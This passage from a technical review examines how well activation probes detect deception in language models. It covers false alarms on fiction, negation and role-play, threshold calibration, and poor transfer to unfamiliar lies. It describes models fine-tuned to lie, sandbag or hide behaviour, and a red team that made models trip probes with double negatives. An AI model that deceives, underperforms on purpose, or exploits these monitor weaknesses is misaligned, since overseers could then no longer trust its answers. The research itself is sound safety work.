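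The gap can be larger when the test data differ from the data developers would otherwise have used to tune the threshold. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that, for models that detect pneumonia in children, choosing the threshold on the test labels gave a balanced accuracy 0.083 higher, on average, than choosing it on separate validation data. Neither medical figure applies to deception probes, but many deception test sets are small enough to have the same problem.

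### How many honest answers a claim requires

A developer can calibrate the threshold correctly, on separate data, and still get the wrong rate by chance. If 10 of 1,000 calibration answers score above the threshold, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. If 1 of 100 does, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

The calculation is simplest when there are no false alarms at all. If the true false positive rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance that n honest answers all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

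p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one alarm. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the following sample sizes.

| Claimed false positive rate | Honest answers needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector with 95% recall needs roughly the false alarm rate in the last row for most of its alarms to be true. If one of the 30,000 answers raised an alarm, the developer would need about 47,000 answers instead.

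A few hundred examples give only a rough estimate of a probe's false alarm rate. In *The Entanglement Wall*, one probe raised a single false alarm on 479 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.2%. On a million harmless prompts, those two rates would mean about 2,000 and 12,000 false alarms.

Gao's calibration method sets a threshold only if there are enough honest cases to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is within the target. For a target of 5% the minimum is 59 cases, and the same formula gives 299 for a target of 1%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest honest score, which may leave very little recall. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent honest cases, too few even for a target of 10%, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting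 false positive rate of zero as a success.

The cases also have to be independent for the table to apply. Thirty thousand answers to slight variations of 100 questions, or 30,000 steps from a few hundred agent runs, would provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent cases.

A larger calibration sample does not help if its answers differ from the responses the detector later checks. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of cases gave them on 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another on the test data. The difference between the calibration data and the data checked later may be greater when a probe calibrated on ordinary chat is used on fiction, role-play or a coding agent's output.

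## What makes a probe fire on honest text

Deception probes have fired on fiction, sarcasm, code, denials and truthful answers that break an instruction, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary chat does little to prevent these false alarms. A probe learns whatever separates the deceptive examples in its training data from the honest ones. Those differences include features other than deception, which honest text often has too.

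### How a probe picks up the wrong feature

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the problem with an image classifier. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animals, and would then label a cow on sand as a camel.

When two clues separate the training examples equally well, a linear probe usually relies on both. Suppose two features equal 1 in every deceptive training example and 0 in every honest one. One reflects an intent to mislead, and the other reflects that the model is speaking as a character. To separate the examples well, the probe needs the two weights to add up to, say, 4. Logistic regression commonly penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for weights of 2 and 2 but 16 for weights of 4 and 0, so training splits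 the weight between the two features.

With a constant of −2, this probe gives deceptive training examples a score of +2 and honest ones −2. An honest short story has the character feature but not the intent feature, so it scores 0. The threshold comes from ordinary chat, which has neither feature and scores around −2. A threshold of −1 would therefore pass nearly all of the chat and flag nearly every story.

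Probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, have failed in this way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes standard training data in which no benign example shared the attacks' formatting. At its default threshold, a probe trained on these data flagged at least 94% of harmless requests that were formatted like attacks.

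### Negated statements and denials

An early test showed that probes can fail on simple negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks as probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so random guessing would have been right more often.

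A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original, so its accuracy on negated statements would be about 18%. The observed accuracies fall between 18% and chance. The probes may have relied partly on whether the main words of a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do.

These probes predicted truth, but lie detectors have similar trouble. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, built one for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using the contrasting instructions from *Representation Engineering*. When Levy made the model answer "Do you like dogs?", the detector fired on "No" but not on "Yes". It also fired quite consistently on the model's statements that it had no personal preferences.

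Al Zami and colleagues built a direction by contrasting characters who falsely deny knowledge with honest ones. It flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", true or false, although developers often want an honest assistant to give such replies. Negation is also easy to exploit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team set off many spurious probe activations by training models to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options.

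### Fiction, code and unfamiliar words

Levy asked whether the detector was specific, meaning that it did not fire on honest text. It did detect lies. On a scale from 0 for dishonest to 1 for honest, about three quarters of its token scores on requested lies were below 0.1, and about three quarters of those on facts were above 0.8. It also fired when the model made up answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

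The detector also fired on fiction. Levy compared 20 requests for creative writing, including a story about a robot's first emotions, with 20 requests for factual writing, including a history of the Silk Road. The detector scored the fiction as much more dishonest.

Correct code and reasoning also triggered the detector. It fired when the model wrote a Python function to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less when the phrase was "hello world". It also responded differently to a sum about spending 3 of 10 dollars when Levy replaced the dollars with imaginary "qubiots". Levy suggested that the detector was picking up anything other than the recall of familiar facts, which would fit its training data, where the honest examples were all plain factual statements.

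Levy's evidence is mostly token scores on small sets of prompts, so it doesn't give a false positive rate for fiction or code. The triggers also varied by model. A detector built the same way for Phi-3 mostly didn't fire on fiction or reasoning, but it also failed to detect invented answers. One for Wizard-Vicuna 7B fired on code and reasoning, whether or not the wording was common. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's triggers apply to another. Natarajan and colleagues also found false alarms on fiction with Gemma 2 9B, where a probe trained with Apollo's default instructions flagged many innocuous stories.

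### Sarcasm, recitals and text about deception

A detector can flag honest text that describes a falsehood. In one of Levy's examples, the model explained a common misconception and then gave the facts. The detector scored the explanation as dishonest up to the 23rd token, where the correction began, although the whole answer was honest.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured false positive rates on several kinds of harmless falsehood. They tested the Apollo probe and a second probe from the same paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, both on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The second probe was trained on role-play scenarios where a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest because the model was openly playing a game or doing a task.

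| Test | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a statement with an obviously ironic falsehood | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Gives a silly false answer, as the game requires | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speaks a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Completes a statement as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% for the Apollo probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
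| Alien | Completes a statement as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase and translation | Rewords or translates a character's lie | Below 36% |

False content alone doesn't explain these results. The Apollo probe flagged few of the peasant's answers, even though they included a claim that the human eye can see evil spirits. The low rate for the alien is weaker evidence, because the sample answer correctly names Russia as the largest country.

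The difference between recital and translation is harder to interpret. Both kinds of response repeat lies from the role-play scenarios. But in the sample paraphrase and translation, the model adds its own honest remarks about the wording, which could lower the average score. The prompts also describe different roles, an actor in one and a writing assistant or a translator in the others. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

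### Truthful answers that break an instruction

The Apollo probe's training examples differ only in the instruction, so the probe might respond to instructions that call for lying. von Klinski and colleagues tested this with characters who reject established facts. A model playing a conspiracy theorist, for example, answered that the Moon landing was staged, while the same model with an ordinary prompt answered that it was real. The Apollo probe separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, which means the probe rated the true answer as more deceptive slightly more than half the time.

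Probes may fire on honest text partly because the text disobeys an instruction. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the reply "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The Apollo probe's AUROC on this kind of question was 0.170, so in 83% of comparisons it scored the correct answer as more deceptive. Almost all of the earlier probes they tested made the same mistake.

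In a more realistic case, Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems on the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe with Apollo's default instructions flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to honesty when the role calls for a lie.

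A request for a lie doesn't always cause an alarm, though. When Levy told Mistral-7B to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, it praised them truthfully instead, and the detector classified the answer as honest.

### Averages and maximums flag different texts

The rule for combining token scores affects which honest responses raise an alarm. For example, one hypothetical rule raises an alarm if the average score exceeds 0, and another does so if the highest score exceeds +5.

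| Honest response of 300 tokens | Average | Highest score | Rule that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story with token scores spread evenly from 0 to +2 | +1 | +2 | Average |
| A history answer that scores −1, except for 15 tokens about a myth that score +6 | −0.65 | +6 | Maximum |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens tends to flag text that is unusual throughout, while taking the maximum can flag text because of a passing remark. A few words can be enough to cause a false alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that several probes for harmful intent put so much weight on particular terms that they flagged harmless discussions of game strategy.

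Longer honest answers are also more likely to be flagged when a probe applies a threshold to the maximum token score. If the threshold flags 1% of honest 100-token chat answers, and token scores are independent, it would flag about 10% of honest answers with 1,000 tokens and 40% of those with 5,000. Errors probably cluster, as with the steps of an agent's run, so the real increase would be smaller. The average token score usually becomes steadier as answers get longer.

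No rule seems to be best for every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum worked best for detecting social and governance content, but reading only the last token worked best for environmental content. In Natarajan and colleagues' comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of which tokens to use explained only 0.6% of the variation in AUROC, though it could still have a larger effect on false alarms at a fixed threshold.

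Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) also compared ways of combining token scores. Gupta and colleagues cite their work for the warning that averaging can hide a brief deception. Parrack and colleagues also built a "deception dilution" dataset. Natarajan and colleagues say it exposed spurious correlations in probes trained on contrasting instructions.

### Adding difficult honest examples

Training a probe on the kind of text it misclassifies helped only partly when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it with negation. They added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original, un-negated scientific facts. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose from about 40% to between 53% and 60%, still far below the accuracy on the originals.

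Levy had more success with fiction. The new training data paired each lie with a piece of fiction as well as a fact, and labelled the fiction honest. The retrained detector no longer treated fiction as dishonest, and it still separated requested lies from facts. But it also still fired on code, reasoning and the phrase "do as i say". The fix worked with logistic regression but not with simpler methods, such as taking the difference between average activations, perhaps because the many superficial differences between fiction and lies obscured the difference in honesty.

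Von Klinski and colleagues tried to break the misleading correlations directly. Some of their training prompts told the model always to give the wrong answer. The researchers then inserted both a right and a wrong answer and labelled each by its truth, so the answer that obeyed the prompt was labelled false. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including those for a probe that Cundy and Gleave had trained on true and false replies to the same prompts.

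| Probe | Both answers after the character's prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cundy and Gleave's probe | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Cundy and Gleave's data kept their probe from using the prompt as a clue, but the probe could still use obedience. The new training data targeted that clue, so the perfect score in the last row is unsurprising. The result for the character answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other misleading clues probably remain, though. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but its AUROC on the character answers was 0.171.

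Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts balanced between honest and deceptive and controlled for length and number of messages. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model's reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and the data include all four combinations. If the model lies and then admits it, the final reply is honest, so a probe that only detects an earlier lie will get many of these examples wrong.

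### More specific instructions and questions

Natarajan and colleagues changed the instructions used to train probes, writing 16 instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception and seven control pairs for behaviour such as joking, role-play and ignorance. The control probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. This suggests that the deception probes aren't just detecting jokes or role-play, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms they avoid.

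The specific deception pairs did correct some errors. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the truthful Boeing answer as honest. On the benchmark data where such cases were common, the best of the 16 pairs raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.697 would still make many mistakes.

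A follow-up question can remove some of the effect of context. Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply and used the difference between the two scores. Suppose an honest agent is asked whether it worked on a hidden side task, and "No" scores −2 while "Yes" scores +1. Subtracting the "Yes" score from the "No" score gives −3. If an unusual context adds 4 to both scores, "No" rises to +2 and might raise an alarm by itself, but the difference is still −3. The subtraction can't remove effects that differ between the two replies.

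The wording of the question mattered too. For the SHADE-Arena tests of agents with hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. In the long BashArena runs, less specific questions produced false positives, so they asked directly about a hidden side task. Asking directly is less helpful when auditors don't know what kind of misconduct they are looking for.

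### Right about the wrong target

Some of these alarms may occur because the probe correctly detects something other than an intent to deceive. Gupta and colleagues' recital test reused lines in which a character lies, and the role-play probe had been trained on scenarios like these. As expected, it fired when an actor spoke the lines. The model was representing a lie, even though it wasn't trying to fool anyone.

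Which remedy to use depends on whether role-play counts as lying. Von Klinski and colleagues want a detector to flag a character's falsehoods, because users see the same incorrect content regardless of why the model produced it. Levy trained a detector to ignore fiction, so each would count some of the other's successes as errors.

This defence doesn't cover the alarms on working code, a correct sum in the wrong brackets or the truthful Boeing answer, because nobody lies in those cases, not even a fictional character. It also doesn't help an auditor who is looking for strategic deception and has to investigate every alarm. Suppose that 2% of honest traffic is role-play, and that a detector flags 90% of it and 1% of other honest traffic. The overall false positive rate is then 2.8%, and role-play causes almost two thirds of the false alarms. With 95% recall and one deceptive response in 1,000,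 precision is about 3.3%, compared with 8.7% if the detector flagged only 1% of all honest traffic.

An auditor can dismiss many of these alarms by reading the transcript, which usually shows that the model is writing a story or playing a game. A language model that monitors the text could do the same. Parrack and colleagues tested what a probe adds to such a monitor by comparing one that reads only text with one that also receives probe scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that probes can match or outperform text monitors on many tasks. But the text is less help with an alarm on "I do not know", because a true denial can have the same wording as a false one.

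## How probes fail on lies and models unlike their training data

A probe can fail on unfamiliar responses in two ways. Its scores may no longer separate lies from honest answers, so AUROC falls. Or the scores may still separate them but all shift up or down, so a threshold set on ordinary chat is too low or too high. The table shows both problems for an invented probe that raises an alarm on any score above 0.

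| Setting | Honest answers score | Lies score | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −3 to −1 | +1 to +3 | 1 | Catches every lie, with no false alarms |
| All scores 4 lower | −7 to −5 | −3 to −1 | 1 | Misses every lie |
| All scores 4 higher | +1 to +3 | +5 to +7 | 1 | Flags every honest answer |
| Lies score like honest answers | −3 to −1 | −3 to −1 | 0.5 | Misses every lie |

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 in each of the last three rows, so it can't show which problem the probe has. A developer can correct a uniform shift in scores by moving the threshold, using only honest answers from the new setting. If lies and honest answers get the same scores, no threshold will separate them.

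### Near-perfect on familiar lies, weaker on others

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of lies and honest answers that Gemma 2 9B wrote itself. In some, the model played a role that put it under pressure to lie. In others, it tried to convince someone of a falsehood or deliberately did badly on a test.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's default instructions | 0.689 on average |
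| Best single instruction pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best instruction pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on part of the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The last row shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups almost perfectly within a dataset, but the default probe's direction misses much of it. Near-perfect scores can also come from a quirk of the dataset, such as the wording of the prompts that produced the lies, so they don't prove that the activations hold a clean signal of deception.

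The default probe's AUROC varied widely around its average. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on the dataset with the truthful Boeing answer. When AUROC is below 0.5, the probe flags a larger share of honest answers than of lies at some thresholds. At those thresholds, the likelihood ratio is below 1, so an alarm is evidence that the response is honest.

The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A developer who knew what kind of lie to expect might therefore choose the wording to match. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a set of examples for each of their 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained with the matching instructions beat the default probe on 12 sets but was among the three best on only eight. They also split each of the original datasets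 in half and picked the best instruction pair on one half. The same pair was best on the other half 45% of the time, versus about 6% by chance. Matching the wording helps, but the developer needs either examples of the lies or a good guess about them.

Training on these more varied instructions also doesn't improve probes on every model. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo-style probes this way and tested them on many models, the median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

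Probes trained on real lies also perform worse on unfamiliar material. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on other types. In a similar test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Al Zami and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.732. Six of their 30 combinations of training and test data scored below chance.

The simplicity of linear probes can't fully explain why they fail on unfamiliar types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to Gemma 3 models and trained those weights so that the models would answer whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

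Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench to measure this kind of transfer. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instruction pairs had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets at the benchmark's 1% threshold.

The benchmark's probe also ranked responses poorly, so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain all of its errors. Its average AUROC was 0.682 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 0.570 on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 0.530 on Qwen2.5-72B and 0.527 on Gemma 3 27B. Some of the weakness came from the choice of layer, since a similar probe at Llama's middle layer averaged 0.778.

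The hardest dataset contains the false denials of hazardous knowledge, on which the benchmark's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.12. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't identify these lies either, because the text doesn't show what the model being judged knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them.

### How a probe can rank answers backwards

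An AUROC of 0.5 suggests that a probe's scores no longer separate lies from honest responses, whereas an AUROC of 0.12 means that the probe usually scores lies lower than honest responses. Reversing every score would raise the 0.12 to 0.88, so the activations still contain information that distinguishes most of the lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training data can cause such a reversal. In the paper's game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trains a probe to read the secret bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the answer the model should give always matches the secret bit, so the probe may learn to read either one.

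A simplified version shows what happens next. Let t be the secret bit and a the answer the model ought to give, and suppose that the activations represent both:

score = u·t + v·a

With an ally, a = t, so the score is (u + v)·t. Training can make the sum of the two weights large, but it doesn't determine how much of the sum belongs to each. With a rival, a = 1 − t, and the score becomes

score = (u − v)·t + v

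The probe ranks the secret bits correctly if u is larger than v, but ranks all of them backwards if v is even slightly larger. A small change in how strongly the model represents its answer could therefore take the AUROC from 1 to 0, while the probe's results on allies stayed perfect.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival, then tested whether probes at the last layer could detect the true bit. Probes trained only on allies ranked the bits almost exactly backwards on rivals, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. An AUROC of 1 means that a probe ranks every 1 above every 0, and an AUROC of 0 means the reverse. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true bit.

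In a second experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu changed only the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals, then tested two probes on conversations with one of the wordings. One probe had been trained on that wording and the other on a different one. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On rival conversations, the probe trained on the same wording had an AUROC of 0.080, and the other had 0.986. A developer with only honest conversations could not have told which probe would fail.

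The reversal did not occur in two models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

The remedy is also hard to apply outside a game. Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have until someone catches the model in a lie. In this experiment, training on both kinds also roughly doubled the number of training examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers, but Gemma lied to rivals only some of the time.

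Jayabahu doesn't claim that earlier below-chance results arose this way, but the mechanism would fit the Boeing case if the probe had learned to treat obedience as honesty.

### Models trained to lie

Most of the lies in these benchmarks came from prompts that requested or encouraged them. Auditors may worry more about models that learned to lie during training. To study such models, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B into 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind of model invents academic citations in answers about AI safety, another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English, and others believe they know the user's gender. Each model admits the behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

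The test questions ask directly about the hidden behaviour. Control questions ask about things the model has no reason to hide, such as whether it knows the user's hair colour. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They also checked whether the models acted on that belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, when asked to translate a user's sentence into French, a model that believed the user was a woman chose feminine endings.

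Cooney and colleagues trained and calibrated new detectors for every organism. The table gives the detectors' median results alongside results for prompted lies. The last detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and doesn't use activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
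|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, while its AUROC fell much less. Even a correctly placed threshold could give nearly the same result, so this gap does not show that the threshold was misplaced. If the scores of honest answers and lies follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags exactly 1% of the honest answers in the test, the AUROC determines the recall. The last column assumes that one response in 1,000 is deceptive.

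| AUROC | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 83 | 7.7% |
| 0.91 | 33% | 33 | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 9 | 0.8% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 4 | 0.4% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 and 9% recall at a 1% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the observed 0.52. A moderate-looking fall in AUROC can therefore remove most of a probe's recall at a strict threshold, which lowers precision even if the false positive rate stays the same.

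Real scores don't follow these curves exactly. The curves predict a recall of about 30% for Al Zami and colleagues' detector, which has an average AUROC of 0.899, but its actual recall was 47%. The Apollo probe also caught many more prompted lies than its AUROC of 0.91 would imply at that false-alarm rate.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the organisms means that its recall exceeded its false positive rate by four percentage points, but doesn't show whether it mostly missed lies or mostly raised false alarms. It could have caught 5% of the lies and flagged 1% of the honest answers, or caught 54% and flagged 50%. Misses seem more likely, because the threshold was strict and the probe ranked lies too poorly to put many above it. False alarms could also have contributed, because many honest answers to the control questions were probably denials, which have set off other probes.

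Lowering the threshold would improve the balanced accuracy but would not make the alarms more reliable. Under the same bell curves, the best possible balanced accuracy at an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.68. The threshold that achieves it flags 32% of honest answers, and each alarm only about doubles the odds that an answer is deceptive.

Cooney and colleagues also separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the kind of lie by prompting an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B to behave like the models that hide what they know about the user's gender. The Apollo probe was already weak on this kind of lie without fine-tuning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the fine-tuned models.

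A language model that read the model organisms' written reasoning detected the trained lies best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

### More capable models and prompted lies

Results on prompted lies are more encouraging. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that called for lies, for example through role-play or threats, and 64 that called for honesty. For all four detectors, including the one that reads the model's reasoning, balanced accuracy tended to rise with the model's score on a general capability index. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that balanced accuracy always rose with capability.

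The trend has many exceptions. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on three of the stronger models, but it was 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison. That was no better than on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which ranked near the bottom for capability. The trend also covers only lies that prompts requested. The 13 organisms come from two closely related models of the same size, so they can't show whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models become more capable.

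### Why probes transfer poorly

Researchers offer three main explanations for poor transfer: narrow training data, real differences between kinds of deception, and changes in style or persona. The evidence for them overlaps, and more than one could be true.

If training data are too narrow, more examples of the same lies shouldn't help much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found that adding them lowered AUROC on new types of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. It also found that much larger probes transferred only slightly better.

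More varied training data have helped in some studies. When Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, AUROC averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. They also replaced the usual instruction pairs with lies and honest answers written by Llama, which raised the average AUROC on Liars' Bench by 0.100. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against its own belief. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. This shows that one direction in a model's activations can detect several known kinds of lie, but not that it would detect a new kind.

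Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets didn't help their fine-tuned detectors catch types of lie outside the training data. The labels may be part of the reason, since an AI judge changed about a quarter of them on review. Some of the responses labelled as lies may also not have been lies. In one setting, a model picks an answer because a star marks it, then gives a reason that doesn't mention the star. If the model has no access to the real cause of its choice, it isn't hiding anything for a lie detector to find.

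Hopkins and colleagues' transfer results support the idea that detectors learn surface features. Training on false denials of one ability helped detectors catch deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also claims to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. They found surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lying did.

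In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about another, such as science. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations. This may not show that probes work on unfamiliar kinds of lies, because the same template produced the lies in every subject. Nyoma acknowledged that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

Personas can also make probes fail. Besides the test with square brackets, von Klinski and colleagues ran two others. In one, earlier examples made a false answer the likely one. In the other, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A probe that relies on likelihood, obedience or a character's beliefs can do well on its training data but fail when a persona separates these from the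 truth.

There is also evidence that deception takes several forms inside a model, so no single direction captures all of it. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) used a single direction to detect deception in Gemma 3 models and got AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80. Probes with five or more dimensions recovered the rest of the signal. Moustafa and colleagues repeatedly removed the most useful direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Detection got worse, but the signal didn't disappear uniformly, which suggests it is partly spread over several directions.

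These forms still seem to have much in common. In Natarajan and colleagues' study, the scores from probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated, at 0.85 on average. The probes could all be detecting the same deception signal, or they could be relying on the same shortcut.

Reliance on surface features is the best-supported explanation for the sharpest failures, because experimenters can produce those failures by changing the context or style and can often undo them with better training examples. It is less convincing as an explanation for every failure. For example, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 on the prompted lies about a user's gender, and nobody has shown that changing the wording would raise it.

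### Repairing style and selecting directions

Kumar tested the style explanation directly. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the text changed in style. After Kumar added examples in varied styles to the training data, the probes recovered to an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Probes had at first seemed more fragile on larger models, but the new training data worked for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concluded that narrow training data, not model size, had caused the apparent trend.

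This fix is practical because a developer can rewrite existing examples in new styles without finding new kinds of lies, but for the same reason it may not help much when the lies themselves are different. Kumar's probes also failed to transfer between domains, which Kumar attributed to the domains occupying different directions in the activations.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the same training examples but restricted the probe's input. They first found the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, the directions along which the activations vary most in the training data. They trained the probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. The table shows how AUROC depends on which components the probe can use.

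| Probe | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is an upper limit for this approach. Yoo and Skapars added one component at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. With about 15 components, the probe came close to the performance of one trained on that dataset. The role-play data therefore contained the components needed for transfer, but ordinary training gave weight to others that happened to separate the role-play examples. Keeping only the components that the original probe relied on most didn't improve transfer.

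A developer facing unknown lies wouldn't have those labels. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples at each end of a component and judge whether the contrast between them looked general or specific to the scenarios. This recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. An AUROC of 0.662 would still give very few correct alarms at a strict threshold. The method has had only one test, on one model and one training dataset.

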